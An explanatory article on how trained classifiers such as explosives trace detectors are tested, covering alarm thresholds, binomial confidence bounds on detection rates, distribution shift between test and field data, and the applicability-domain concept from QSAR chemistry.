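# The applicability domain of a trained classifier, and why good test results may not hold in the field

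## How a trained detector turns a measurement into an alarm

A trained classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes using a rule derived from examples. Its developers collect inputs whose class they know, such as instrument readings from explosives and from hand cream. A fitting procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the known classes as closely as possible. Spam filters and some chemical detectors work this way.

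The training examples limit where anyone should trust a classifier's rule. A classifier returns an answer for any input in the right format, even one unlike everything its developers fitted it to, and the answer looks the same either way. Chemists encountered this problem early and named the set of inputs on which a model's predictions have a stated reliability its "applicability domain". The problem is unusually severe in explosives detection, because developers can test a detector on as many known samples as they can afford and still almost never see how it responds to a real bomb.

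### One sample, from swipe to alarm

Some explosives detectors look for the bulk of a bomb, usually with X-rays, while trace detectors look for the residue left by handling one. *Machine learning improves trace explosive selectivity* (Zeiri, Fisher and colleagues, 2020) reports that most airports and border crossings that look for traces use ion mobility spectrometry. This technique sorts electrically charged molecules by how fast they drift through a gas. *IMS-based Trace Explosives Detectors for First Responders* (Verkouteren, Gillen and colleagues, 2005) describes what happens to a sample inside a desktop instrument of this kind.

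An officer rubs a cloth over a laptop or a suitcase handle and puts the cloth into the machine. Suppose the cloth has picked up a single 50-micrometre grain of RDX, the explosive in C-4. The grain weighs about 100 nanograms, and most instruments alarm reliably on 3 nanograms. A heater at around 200 °C turns the grain to vapour, and a small radioactive source, usually nickel-63, gives the vapour molecules an electric charge. A shutter opens, and an electric field pulls the charged molecules down a tube towards a collector, against a stream of gas that slows some of them more than others. They commonly arrive within 15 milliseconds. Plotting the current at the collector against arrival time gives a spectrum with peaks at characteristic positions.

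The spectrum is the measurement, and it also contains peaks from the cloth and from the gas that helps with the charging. Changes in air pressure shift all the drift times, so the instrument corrects them against a reference substance.

Software next reduces the spectrum to descriptors, the numbers by which an input is represented to a model. In the simplest design the manufacturer supplies a library that gives each explosive a window of drift times, and the software reads off the height of any peak inside the window. That height serves as the alarm metric, the number a detector computes for each input and compares with a threshold. If the peak in the RDX window is higher than the threshold, the machine sounds an alarm and displays "RDX". (Some instruments insist on two RDX peaks.)

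A rule like this uses only a small part of the spectrum, which is not enough for some substances. For example, instruments typically detect only the nitrate part of ammonium nitrate, and nitrates are also present in fertiliser and polluted air. Zeiri and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on a small database of spectra to distinguish three nitrate explosives from environmental nitrates and blank samples.

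Felizzato, Iacobellis and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Driven Data Fusion of Chromatograms, Plasmagrams, and IR Spectra*, tried both a fixed rule and trained classifiers on TATP, a homemade explosive. The fixed rule required a peak above 1 nanoampere within 2% of TATP's known mobility. One trained classifier was a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that learns a boundary around examples of one substance. It computes each new spectrum's signed distance from that boundary, and the detector reports TATP when the distance exceeds a chosen cutoff. Another was linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sums of descriptors that best separate the classes. Linear discriminant analysis recognised all the TATP spectra, while the fixed rule recognised 64%.

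The trained detector and the fixed-rule detector decide whether to alarm in the same way, by comparing one number, the alarm metric, with a threshold. They differ in where that number comes from. A peak height is a current at a collector, whatever the sample was, but a classifier's score gets its meaning from the training examples and may mean little for a sample that resembles none of them.

### Where to put the threshold

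A trial of a detector can end in four ways. If a threat is present, the detector either alarms (a detection) or stays silent (a miss). If no threat is present, it either alarms (a false alarm) or correctly stays silent. Two rates summarise these outcomes. The probability of detection is the chance that the detector alarms on a threat drawn from a stated population, and testers estimate it by dividing the number of detections by the number of trials with a threat. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the detector alarms on a harmless input drawn from a stated population, and testers estimate it by dividing the number of false alarms by the number of trials without a threat.

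A detector's probability of detection applies only to a stated population. The detector has one probability for 3 nanograms of RDX on clean cotton and possibly a very different one for Semtex on a greasy zip. The word "threat" also needs a definition. Nitroglycerin is both an explosive and a heart medicine, so a detector that alarms on a patient's pills has identified the chemical correctly even though there is no bomb. Verkouteren and colleagues classify such cases separately as nuisance alarms.

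If we compute the alarm metric for many threats and many harmless inputs, we can draw a histogram of each group. The National Academies' *Threat-Decision Paradigm*, which describes such histograms for baggage scanners, calls the metric the "decision variable". Each histogram forms a hump, and electronic drift, random noise and the variety of what people pack, from food to hairdryers, all widen it. The threat hump lies at higher values, but its lower end usually overlaps the upper end of the harmless hump. Any threshold in the overlap leaves some threats below it and some harmless inputs above it.

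The National Research Council's *Existing and Potential Standoff Explosives Detection Techniques* (2004) gives a worked example in which both curves are normal (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 1.5, the harmless one centred on 10 and the threat one on 15. The areas under the curves to the right of three possible thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold | Probability of detection | Threats missed | False-alarm rate |
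|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.04% | 50% |
| 12 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| 14 | 74.8% | 25.2% | 0.4% |

Moving the threshold from 12 to 14 nearly eliminates false alarms, but the detector then misses a quarter of the threats. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the probability of detection against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve. To get a better curve, engineers have to push the humps further apart or make them narrower.

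Sometimes the readings with and without the target are far enough apart that a threshold can prevent false alarms without missing the target. Young, Fan and colleagues (2013), in *Application of Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves for Explosives Detection*, sampled the air in containers with and without smokeless gunpowder. Their benchtop instrument had a false-alarm rate of 0.06 at its lowest threshold, and a higher threshold could bring that to zero while still detecting every gunpowder sample. For checked-baggage scanners, a National Academies committee that studied false alarms described the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections as unavoidable. It noted that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening in the United States, puts detection first, and that the agency estimates each percentage point of false alarms costs the government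 millions of dollars a year.

A low false-alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are genuine. If P_d is the probability of detection, P_f the false-alarm rate and π the share of inputs that really are threats, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a given alarm is genuine:

P(threat | alarm) = P_d π / [P_d π + P_f (1 − π)]

The National Research Council points out that a detector with a 99% probability of detection and a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about 5,000 false alarms if it is used on the 500,000 people at a large sporting event. If one person in the crowd is carrying a bomb, the chance that any given alarm is correct is about 1 in 5,000. Testers cannot estimate the base rate π from their own trials, because they chose how many samples would contain explosive.

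### Training data, test data and field data

A classifier learns from training data. Its developers then evaluate it on test data, which should be separate measurements because a program can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Field data are the measurements the detector takes in use, from the cloths, bags and sleeves of actual travellers. A distribution shift is a difference between the populations from which two data sets came.

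Before buying a detector, an agency runs a test campaign, a planned series of trials on known samples, to find out whether the machine meets a detection standard set beforehand. *TSA Should Ensure Screening Technologies Continue to Meet Detection Requirements after Deployment* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, explains that such a standard specifies the items a machine must find, the minimum rate at which it must detect them and the maximum rate at which it may wrongly flag other items.

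*Statistical analysis for explosives detection system test and evaluation* (Lukow and Weatherall, 2022) describes how trace detectors go through such trials. Technicians transfer dry explosive residue onto standard surfaces meant to mimic the things officers swipe. They usually test several explosives on several surfaces, and they run blank samples to check for false alarms. One hypothetical campaign in the paper has two explosives on three surfaces, with ten trials of each pairing, for a total of 60. The observed alarm rate is the share of trials that end in an alarm. The probability of detection can be estimated from it only within bounds that depend on the number of trials.

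Verkouteren and colleagues describe a much simpler test for police and fire services. The kit consists mainly of four squeeze bottles, three with an explosive dissolved in alcohol and one with alcohol alone. The user puts one drop on a clean swab, lets it dry and checks that the detector responds correctly. Verkouteren and colleagues also require a false alarm rate of no more than 5% for detectors that will screen the public.

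This effort goes into manufactured samples because real threats almost never appear in labelled data, meaning inputs whose true class has been recorded. One reason is that real threats are rare. On a typical day in 2019, according to GAO, TSA screened about 2.8 million people, 5.1 million carry-on bags and 1.4 million checked bags. Almost none of them had any connection to a bomb.

The labels are also a problem. An officer who investigates an alarm learns whether it was false, but a bag that raises no alarm normally goes on its way, and if it contained explosive, nobody at the checkpoint finds out. Field records can therefore provide plenty of information about false alarms but almost none about misses. In practice, they have often provided little about false alarms either. The National Academies committee found that baggage scanners could record such data but that nobody was collecting or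 analysing them comprehensively.

Staging threats in the field would fill part of the gap, but the TSA told GAO that testing with live explosives in airports is not feasible, according to the news site FedScoop. Even a good collection of past threats would become outdated. The TSA's 2016 ranked list of likely explosive materials had more than 300 entries. The National Research Council advised designers to assume that the threat is constantly changing, and warned that an attacker may deliberately make a device look like background.

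So the threat samples in both the training and test data tend to come from a laboratory, quite possibly the same one. The harmless samples could come from the field, though blank swabs are much easier to get.

### Two kinds of model from chemistry

Much of the careful thinking about when to trust a trained model comes from chemists, including those who build QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship) models, which predict a chemical's properties from its structure. The inputs, called descriptors, might be the molecule's weight, the number of rings in it or its preference for fat over water. In 1981 the toxicologist Könemann published a classic example, which predicts how poisonous a substance is to guppies from one descriptor. He fitted it to 50 industrial pollutants and got log(1/LC50) = 0.87 log P − 4.87. Here P is the ratio of the substance's concentration in octanol, an oily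 alcohol, to its concentration in water, and LC50 is the concentration, in micromoles per litre, that kills half the fish. For a substance with a log P of 3, the equation gives an LC50 of about 180. It will also give a figure for a molecule that nobody has ever made. Other QSAR models are classifiers, which compute a score and use a threshold to sort chemicals into categories, such as those that damage DNA and those that don't.

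A trained trace detector is a chemometric model, meaning a statistical model of chemical measurements. Felizzato, Sabo and colleagues (2025), in *Laser Desorption-Ion Mobility Spectrometry of Explosives for Forensic and Security Applications*, built one for crime scenes. They put small spots of dissolved explosive on surfaces such as steel, drywall and PVC, heated the spots with a laser and recorded the spectra, with 12 repeats for each substance. They put every point of the spectrum on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to reduce each spectrum to four weighted sums that together preserved 87% of the variation between spectra. Linear discriminant analysis used these four numbers to assign each spectrum to a class. The team fitted the model on 70% of the samples and tested it on the other 30%. The model could not separate RDX from C-4, which is 91% RDX, so they merged the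 two into one class. They also merged PETN with Semtex 1A, which is mostly PETN. With the merged classes, and with each fifth of the data used in turn as the test set, the model classified every sample correctly.

Felizzato and his colleagues expected their 100% score to drop as more data came in. They had tested spots of known explosive with one prototype. An investigator would point the same instrument at a kitchen table filmed with cooking oil and cleaning products, and perhaps at an explosive that was never in the data. The score alone can't tell us whether the detector would do as well there. When do a detector's test results justify conclusions about its performance in the field?

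## What a test campaign proves when test and field data match

Test results are easiest to interpret when the test samples come from the same population that the detector will meet in the field. Then only chance can make the results misleading. In a campaign with 20 threats, a detector that finds 90% of threats will find all 20 about one time in eight, and 16 or fewer about as often. So testers need to work out which detection probabilities are compatible with the alarm rate they saw.

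### From a count of alarms to a bound

Suppose that each trial with a threat ends in an alarm with the same unknown probability p, and that no trial affects another. The chance of exactly x alarms in n trials is then binomial:

P(x) = n! / [x! (n − x)!] · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

The testers know x and want to estimate p. They choose a small risk of error α, such as 5%, and find the value of p at which the chance of x or more alarms is α. If the true p were lower, x or more alarms would be even less likely. This value is the lower confidence bound, with confidence level 1 − α. Testers who always use this procedure with α = 5% will overstate the probability of detection in at most 5% of campaigns. Lukow and Weatherall recommend a one-sided bound of this kind for trace detectors because it is not a problem if a detector performs better than predicted.

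When every trial ends in an alarm, the calculation is short. The chance of n alarms in n trials is p^n, so the bound is α^(1/n). With 60 alarms in 60 trials the 95% bound is 0.05^(1/60), or 95.1%. With 3 alarms in 3 trials it is only 36.8%, so a perfect score does not support even a 50% probability of detection. (A detector that works half the time will pass three trials one time in eight.)

In *Pass-Fail Testing*, Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009) rearrange the formula to show that the smallest number of trials that can establish a required probability p is log α / log p, rounded up. At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), it gives these figures.

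| Probability of detection to establish | Trials needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The same test result supports different claims at different confidence levels. Gilliam and colleagues calculate that 29 correct responses in 30 trials support a probability of correct response above 95% with 44% confidence, above 90% with 81% confidence, or above 85% with 95% confidence. An agency therefore has to set both the probability and the confidence level before testing starts, or a vendor can pick whichever pair sounds best.

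Misses lower the bound quickly. In Lukow and Weatherall's main example, a detector alarms on 18 of 20 samples. The alarm rate is 90%, but the result supports a detection probability of only 75% at 90% confidence. If the true probability were 75%, the chance of 18 or more alarms would be about 9%, just within the 10% risk the testers accepted.

Good detectors often fail the smallest possible campaign. A machine with a true probability of detection of 99% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 samples, and a single miss means the test fails to establish a 95% probability of detection. If the testers run 93 trials, they can allow one miss, and the same machine then passes about three times in four. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted rate. To pass that system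 95% of the time, while passing a system at the permitted limit only 5% of the time, testers need roughly ten times as many trials as the zero-miss minimum.

Engineers often replace the binomial distribution with a normal curve of the same mean, np, and standard deviation, √(np(1 − p)). Lukow and Weatherall reject this for small campaigns because a normal curve is symmetric and extends past n, whereas the binomial counts for a good detector cluster near the maximum of n alarms. For 10 alarms in 10 trials, at 90% confidence, their normal table gives a probability of detection of 85% and their binomial table gives 75%. (Both tables use steps of five percentage points; the exact binomial bound is 79%.) The approximation improves only slowly with more trials, and its error is dangerous because it overstates the probability of detection. A spreadsheet can compute the exact answer just as easily.

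### Pooling trials

Running 60 trials for every combination of explosive and surface would be expensive, so testers want to pool results. Lukow and Weatherall's hypothetical campaign of 60 trials has the following outcomes.

| | Surface A | Surface B | Surface C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 29 of 30 |
| Explosive 2 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 22 of 30 |

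The detector does about equally well with explosive 1 on every surface, so those trials were pooled. The 29 alarms in 30 pooled trials support a detection probability of at least 85% at 90% confidence, up from the 75% supported by 10 alarms in 10 trials on surface A alone.

With explosive 2, the detector missed six samples on surface C and one each on surfaces A and B. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this unlikely if the surface made no difference. Of the 5,852,925 ways to choose which 8 of the 30 trials are misses, 127,035 give such a split, so the probability is 0.022. Lukow and Weatherall conclude that the surfaces differ. For explosive 2, they would combine surfaces A and B and report surface C separately.

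The results of the whole campaign therefore must not be pooled and reported as 51 successes in 60 trials. That total would support a success rate of at least about 77% at 90% confidence, which would appear to apply to everything tested. For explosive 2 on surface C, the 4 successes in 10 trials support a rate of only about 19% at the same confidence.

Passing Fisher's test is weak evidence that the surfaces are alike. With ten trials per surface, scores of 10, 10 and 7 would also pass at the usual 5% level (p = 0.089), and pooling them as 27 of 30 would hide that the detector may be missing almost a third of the threats on one surface. Testers have a better case for pooling if they also have a physical reason to expect the surfaces to behave alike.

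### What the alarm metric adds

A pass-fail count discards the values of the alarm metric. For example, two detectors might both alarm at a score of 100. Their scores on threat samples have a standard deviation of 10, but the first detector's average is 130 and the second's is 150. Both will probably detect 60 of 60 threats, which gives them the same bound of 95.1%. But the first detector's average is three standard deviations above the threshold, and the second's is five. If the scores are normally distributed, the first detector misses one threat in 740 and the second misses one in 3.5 million.

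The difference in margin is useful, but the figure of one in 3.5 million is not credible. Sixty readings are enough to estimate the middle and width of the distribution. They provide almost no information about events rarer than one in sixty, so the miss rate comes from the assumed shape of the curve. If one swab in 50 failed to pick up any explosive and scored near zero, there would be a 30% chance that no such swab turned up in 60 trials. The readings would then fit a normal curve well, but the detector would miss threats about 70,000 times as often as the curve implies. The binomial bound makes no assumption about shape, and its figure of 95.1% would still be correct.

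The lowest threat score depends on a single sample, so it may be no safer a guide than a fitted curve. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) simulated software that estimates shoppers' ages. They set its threshold just above the highest age it gave to anyone under 18, so that it caught every minor in the test. With 60, 600 and 1,500 simulated minors, the thresholds were 23.4, 26.9 and 25.1 years. One outlier made the second threshold the highest, and at that threshold the software would have stopped 29% of adults.

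Ivrissimtzis and colleagues caution that choosing the threshold after the test could make the assessment optimistic. With independent trials and a single metric, the binomial bound still holds if testers set the threshold exactly at the most extreme sample, but not if they try several metrics and keep the one that looks best.

Engineers who inspect aircraft for cracks get more out of the metric by relating it to the size of what they are looking for. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, describe the standard method. Inspectors measure the signal from cracks of known length and fit a straight line, often on logarithmic scales:

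signal = β₀ + β₁ · length + ε

Here ε is normally distributed scatter with standard deviation σ. If the instrument alarms above a threshold t, the probability of detection is

POD(length) = 1 − Φ[(t − β₀ − β₁ · length) / σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The resulting curve climbs from near zero for tiny cracks to near one for long ones. Inspectors usually quote the length at which it reaches 90%, called a90, and a 95% upper confidence bound on that length, called a90/95. In an example with bolt holes, a90/95 is about a quarter longer than a90.

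Collecting more data narrows the gap between the estimated curve and its confidence bound. Xia and colleagues estimate that using 160 cracks instead of 40 would roughly halve it. The scatter among cracks of equal length would stay the same, because it comes from the cracks and the measurement process. They also warn that a study that leaves out an important source of variation can overestimate the chance of detecting small cracks.

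For a trace detector, the mass of explosive takes the place of crack length. *Standard Test Method for Estimating Limits of Detection in Trace Detectors* (E2677, 2026), from the standards organisation ASTM, defines a limit called LOD90. This is the lowest mass on a swab for which there is 90% confidence that a single measurement has at least a 90% chance of detecting the substance and at least a 90% chance of not raising an alarm on a blank. Testers measure several masses around the expected limit, and Lukow and Weatherall give four sets of 12 samples as the optimum. The calculation fits a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with one end cut off. A companion ASTM standard, *Standard Practice for Measuring and Scoring Performance of Trace Explosive Chemical Detectors* (2026), adapts the method to score detectors on eight types of explosive formulation.

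The fitted curve can be wrong here too. ASTM points out that detectors rarely alarm on raw signals. Manufacturers' proprietary software processes them first and may suppress weak ones to avoid false alarms, which can leave a non-normal distribution.

### When the bound holds

The binomial bound needs trials that are independent. Suppose that a technician makes a run of samples from a badly mixed solution, and the detector misses one after another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with two numbers: x, the overall probability of a failure, and λ, the probability that one failure follows another. The chance of n trials without a failure is

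(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]^(n − 1)

If trials are independent, so that λ equals the miss rate x, a detector that misses 10% of threats will catch all 60 in a 60-trial test only 0.2% of the time. If λ is 0.9, it will catch all 60 about 47% of the time. If λ is 1, one failure means that every trial fails, so the detector will get a perfect score 90% of the time however many trials there are, and sixty trials provide no more evidence than one.

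Even slight doubt about whether tests were independent can greatly weaken the evidence they provide, and a long run of successes can't make up for it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a program that has passed 100,000 tests without failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests were independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.000047. If the assessor instead sees a 0.35% chance that the tests were positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1. That is a worst case, calculated from the most pessimistic beliefs compatible with what the assessor has stated, and most real campaigns are probably not so bad.

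The remedy is to count only separate units. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested programs that find cars in laser-scanner recordings made on the road. In one of their data sets, successive frames were half a second apart and showed the same objects from nearly the same place. When they treated frames as independent, 168 of 240 comparisons showed whether or not a program met a limit on wrong detections. When they counted each recording as one unit, only 5 did. Their test sets for rain had about 400 frames but no more than 12 recordings, and 12 flawless recordings can at best show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 22%. Similarly, 60 swabs that one technician prepared from one bottle in one afternoon may be much closer to one trial than to 60.

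Lukow and Weatherall also require the probability of detection to stay constant from trial to trial, as do Gilliam and colleagues. This is stricter than necessary. If the probability varies between trials, the chance of an alarm in all n trials is the product of the individual probabilities, which is never larger than their average raised to the power n. So 60 alarms in 60 trials still support a lower bound of 95.1% on the average probability. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, proved that the standard one-sided bound also holds for the average at the usual confidence levels, except when there is exactly one success. The exception makes little difference in practice. For one alarm in ten trials, the standard 95% bound is 0.51% and the correct one is 0.50%. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the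 average success probability*, give a compact formula for the best possible bound at any confidence level.

However, the test result is an average over the trials the testers ran, on a particular machine during a particular period. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the performance of trace detectors can degrade over time even with preventive maintenance. Results from last spring may therefore overstate how well the same machine performs now.

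The bound also requires that the trials come from the field population, and here extra trials are no help. We can split the error of a test result into two parts:

observed rate − field probability = (observed rate − test probability) + (test probability − field probability)

The first bracket is sampling error. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), so four times as many trials halve it. The second bracket is the mismatch between the two populations, which does not depend on n, so more trials do not reduce it. Suppose a detector finds 98% of laboratory samples but only 80% of the threats it would meet in the field. A typical campaign of 60 trials has one miss and gives a 95% lower confidence bound of about 92% on the detection rate, while a typical campaign of 6,000 trials has 120 misses and gives a bound of 97.7%. The larger campaign costs a hundred times as much, but its bound is further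 from the field rate of 80%.

Test and field data can fail to match even when the test includes every kind of sample found in the field, because the proportions may differ. In Lukow and Weatherall's campaign, the detector found 73% of the explosive 2 samples, a figure that depends on a third of them being on surface C. If four-fifths of field samples were on surfaces like C, the same detection rates on the three surfaces would average 50%. Testers who know the field mix can reweight their trials to match it. Testers can also require the detector to pass separately in every condition. As Patel and Jung note, a system that passes in every condition will pass under any mix, provided that the samples within each condition match those in the field.

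Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion about image classifiers: no test set will ever be large enough to show that one is safe. They start from how low the tolerable failure rates are, for example one failure in 100 million driving hours for a road vehicle. The zero-miss formula would demand about 300 million hours without a failure. They then argue that the people who assemble image sets do not sample at random, and that the mean squared error of a measured accuracy is

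E[ρ²] · (N − 1)/n · (1 − n/N) · σ²

where N is the number of possible images, n the number tested, σ² the variance of the classifier's accuracy from image to image, and ρ the correlation between an image's being chosen and the classifier's getting it right. If ρ is about 0.1 and the testers have used half of all possible images, the result is only as accurate as a random sample of 100. They conclude that testers need to sample at least half the population to get within five percentage points, which is hopeless with 10^20 images.

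That last step does not work, because a correlation of 0.1 is impossible here. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves state that ρ² cannot exceed n/(N − n) when n is less than half of N. For a million images out of 10^20, ρ can be at most one in ten million. The formula shows that the bias of a hand-picked test set could be anything up to the largest possible, but not how large it usually is.

The rest of their argument is sound, and it concerns how a sample is selected, not how large it is. They accept that a large enough random sample gives an accurate measurement. Their example is every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, which can represent that hospital's later X-rays if these do not change much. An airport could measure false alarms in a similar way by swabbing every thousandth passenger for a few months, and the number of swabs needed to check a 5% limit would be easily manageable. No such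 sample is available for real bombs, so the probability of detection always refers to a population that the testers assembled.

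## What an applicability domain is

Regulators consult QSAR models about chemicals that nobody has tested. No one can draw a random sample of the chemicals that companies will submit next year, so a model's average accuracy on past chemicals is only a rough guide to its accuracy on new ones. Chemists developed the applicability domain to assess whether a model can make a reliable prediction for a particular chemical.

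### How regulators came to ask for one

In March 2002, two chemical-industry associations held a workshop in Setubal, Portugal, on when regulators should accept QSAR predictions. The workshop produced six principles, one of which was that a model should come with a definition of its domain of applicability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise chemical regulation, then asked experts to test the principles in eleven case studies. According to the OECD's *The Report from the Expert Group on (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationships* (2004), the experts condensed the six principles into five but changed little of substance. The third of the five is "a defined domain of applicability".

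It does not specify what a good definition looks like. In the notes to the principles, the OECD (2004) explained that QSAR models simplify, so they give reliable predictions only for some structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action. It recommended further work on how to define these limits. The definition that chemists have used most since comes from Netzeva and colleagues' (2005) report of a workshop held by ECVAM, the European Commission's centre for alternatives to animal testing. The domain is "the response and chemical structure space" in which a model "makes predictions with a given reliability", where "response" means the property that the model predicts. The OECD adopted this wording in its 2007 guidance on validating QSAR models and kept it in its *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023).

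The 2007 guidance also applies the idea to the laboratory tests that supply the training data. A model's chemical domain should lie within that of the test protocol. If a fish test does not work for chemicals that do not dissolve in water, a model trained on its results has no basis for predictions about those chemicals.

### Two definitions under one name

Many people use the term for something simpler, the region that the training data cover. Sillé and Hartung (2025), in *AI*, an article about research on chemical exposures, describe the domain of a toxicity model as the structures, exposure scenarios and biological contexts "represented in their training data". If x is an input, T the training data and d some measure of distance, the two definitions are:

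training-data domain = {x : d(x, T) ≤ c}

reliability domain = {x : P(correct prediction for inputs like x) ≥ r}

Here c is a cutoff distance and r is the required reliability. A modeller can work out the training-data domain without new experiments. To find the reliability domain, the modeller would need the true answers for new inputs, but the model is needed because those answers are unavailable. So chemists usually compute the training-data domain and hope that it approximates the reliability domain. The *applicability domain* entry in the glossary of IUPAC, the international chemists' union, refers to the space where predictions "are considered to be reliable", but doesn't specify who considers them reliable or why.

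The OECD's textbook example is a model that predicts the narcotic effect of alcohols from their molecular weight. It is trained on ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol, whose effects lie on a straight line. Pentanol is in the domain because its weight, 88, is between those of butanol (74) and hexanol (102). Methanol is lighter than all the training alcohols and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain, although they belong to the same chemical family.

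The reliability domain has to refer to "inputs like x" because a yes-or-no prediction about one chemical is either right or wrong. A percentage makes sense only for a group, and the choice of group matters. Suppose a classifier classifies 95% of 900 chemicals correctly, and its developer has promised 90%. The developer could add 112 chemicals on which the classifier is right only half the time, and accuracy on the enlarged set would still be just above 90%. Anyone who relied on that figure for one of the 112 would be badly misled. A stated reliability is therefore much more useful if it holds in every recognisable part of the domain.

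### Where the two definitions disagree

Ethyl acetate, a solvent in nail-polish remover, and ethyl chloroacetate differ by one atom. The OECD explains that simple esters such as ethyl acetate act on aquatic animals as narcotics, and that a halogen atom such as chlorine on a plain hydrocarbon chain does not alter this kind of toxicity. But when the halogen is next to the ester's carbonyl group, as in ethyl chloroacetate, the molecule reacts with large biological molecules and is drastically more toxic. Chemists call a pair of molecules with very similar structures and very different effects an activity cliff. If a classifier's threshold lies between the two toxicities, the molecules belong to opposite classes. A model that relies on log P, like Könemann's guppy equation, would predict similar toxicities for both, and a check on the range of log P would accept both.

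Mirror-image molecules are an extreme case. One form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, yet any descriptor computed from the flat structural diagram has the same value for both. The distance between them is therefore zero, and an applicability domain based on those descriptors must include both or neither.

A model can mispredict a chemical's toxicity because the body changes the chemical. The OECD gives the example of 1,4-dihydroxybenzene, which is unexpectedly toxic because it turns into a reactive quinone. The model's descriptors describe the original chemical rather than the quinone that does the damage. To catch such cases, toxicologists add a mechanistic domain, often by listing the arrangements of atoms known to cause particular kinds of toxicity. This approach depends heavily on expert judgement and can exclude only known mechanisms.

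The definitions can also differ in how they treat gaps in the training data. The simplest way to draw a domain is to take the range of each descriptor, but the OECD warns that the resulting box may contain empty spaces. With many descriptors, most of the box may be empty. If we divide the range of each of ten descriptors in half, we get 1,024 compartments, and a training set of 200 molecules leaves at least 824 of them empty. Drawing the smallest convex shape around the data removes empty corners but can still leave gaps in the middle.

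A gap in the training data does not necessarily make predictions worse. Pentanol lies in a gap between butanol and hexanol, and the model predicts it well because the relationship is a straight line. But the training data would not show a bump in the true relationship there, so the reliability of predictions in a gap is unknown.

Finally, a model can be right about inputs far from its training data. Phenols and anilines belong to different chemical classes, but the OECD notes that both generally poison fish by the same mechanism, so one model can predict the toxicity of both. A model trained only on phenols might therefore do well on anilines, even though a check on chemical class would reject them. Whether the two classes count as similar depends on the property being predicted. For example, aromatic amines, which include anilines, have considerable potential to cause mutations, while phenols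 do not.

The drug-discovery company Variational AI goes further in *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*. It argues that image recognition already requires extrapolation far from the training data, that modern algorithms do this successfully, and that they should be able to do the same for small molecules. It adds that it is hard for any algorithm to beat trivial interpolation inside a cautiously drawn domain.

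This is a good argument against assuming that a model stops working where its training data ends. It is a weaker argument against applicability domains in the reliability sense, because a model that often extrapolates well still fails somewhere, and users need to know where. In chemistry, trends can stop suddenly. In one family of aldehydes, the relationship between log P and toxicity no longer holds above ten carbon atoms because the mechanism changes. In another, the trend fails for the first member, acrolein, which is considerably more toxic than expected from the others.

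### Three questions about a single prediction

In *Applicability domain* (2016), Hanser, Barber and colleagues argued that modellers were using one term for several kinds of confidence, which confused users and made it almost impossible to compare the domains of different models. They proposed separating confidence in the model, in the prediction and in the decision. In a later set of slides, *Applicability Domain* (2018), Hanser illustrated the reason for this with a model that is 83% accurate. That figure may be all a company needs to screen a million compounds, but a toxicologist assessing one compound needs to know how far to trust that one prediction.

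| Question | Who sets the limit | What to check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability: is the model meant for this input? | The designer | Excluded classes, such as polymers; descriptor ranges; chemical groups absent from the training data | Do not run the model |
| Reliability: is there enough similar training data? | The user | How close the nearest training examples are, how well they were measured, and how well the model predicted them | Disregard the prediction |
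| Decidability: is the prediction clear-cut? | The user | Whether the nearest examples agree; whether the predicted probability is far from even | Report "undecided" |

A trace detector can fail at any of these steps. If its manufacturer specifies dry swabs and an officer inserts a wet one, the detector isn't applicable. If a dry swab produces a spectrum unlike any in the training data, the alarm metric is unreliable, however high it is. Felizzato and colleagues' laser-based detector confused RDX with C-4, which was a problem of decidability, since the samples were of the kind it was built for and its training data included spectra of both. After the two classes were merged, the detector no longer had to distinguish them.

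The OECD's 2023 framework draws similar distinctions. An assessor checks whether the input is correct, whether the substance is within the domain, whether the prediction is reliable and whether the outcome is fit for its regulatory purpose. Decidability comes under fitness for purpose. If the legal limit for water solubility is 0.10 milligrams per litre and a model well suited to the substance predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty, the regulator still cannot tell which side of the limit the substance is on.

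This procedure doesn't fit well with the framework's definition of the domain. If the domain were the space where predictions have a given reliability, an assessor who had placed a substance inside it would not need to check reliability separately. The OECD says it separates the two to streamline the assessment. In practice, the domain in the framework is whatever boundary the developers have drawn, and the assessor checks reliability separately to catch what the developers left out.

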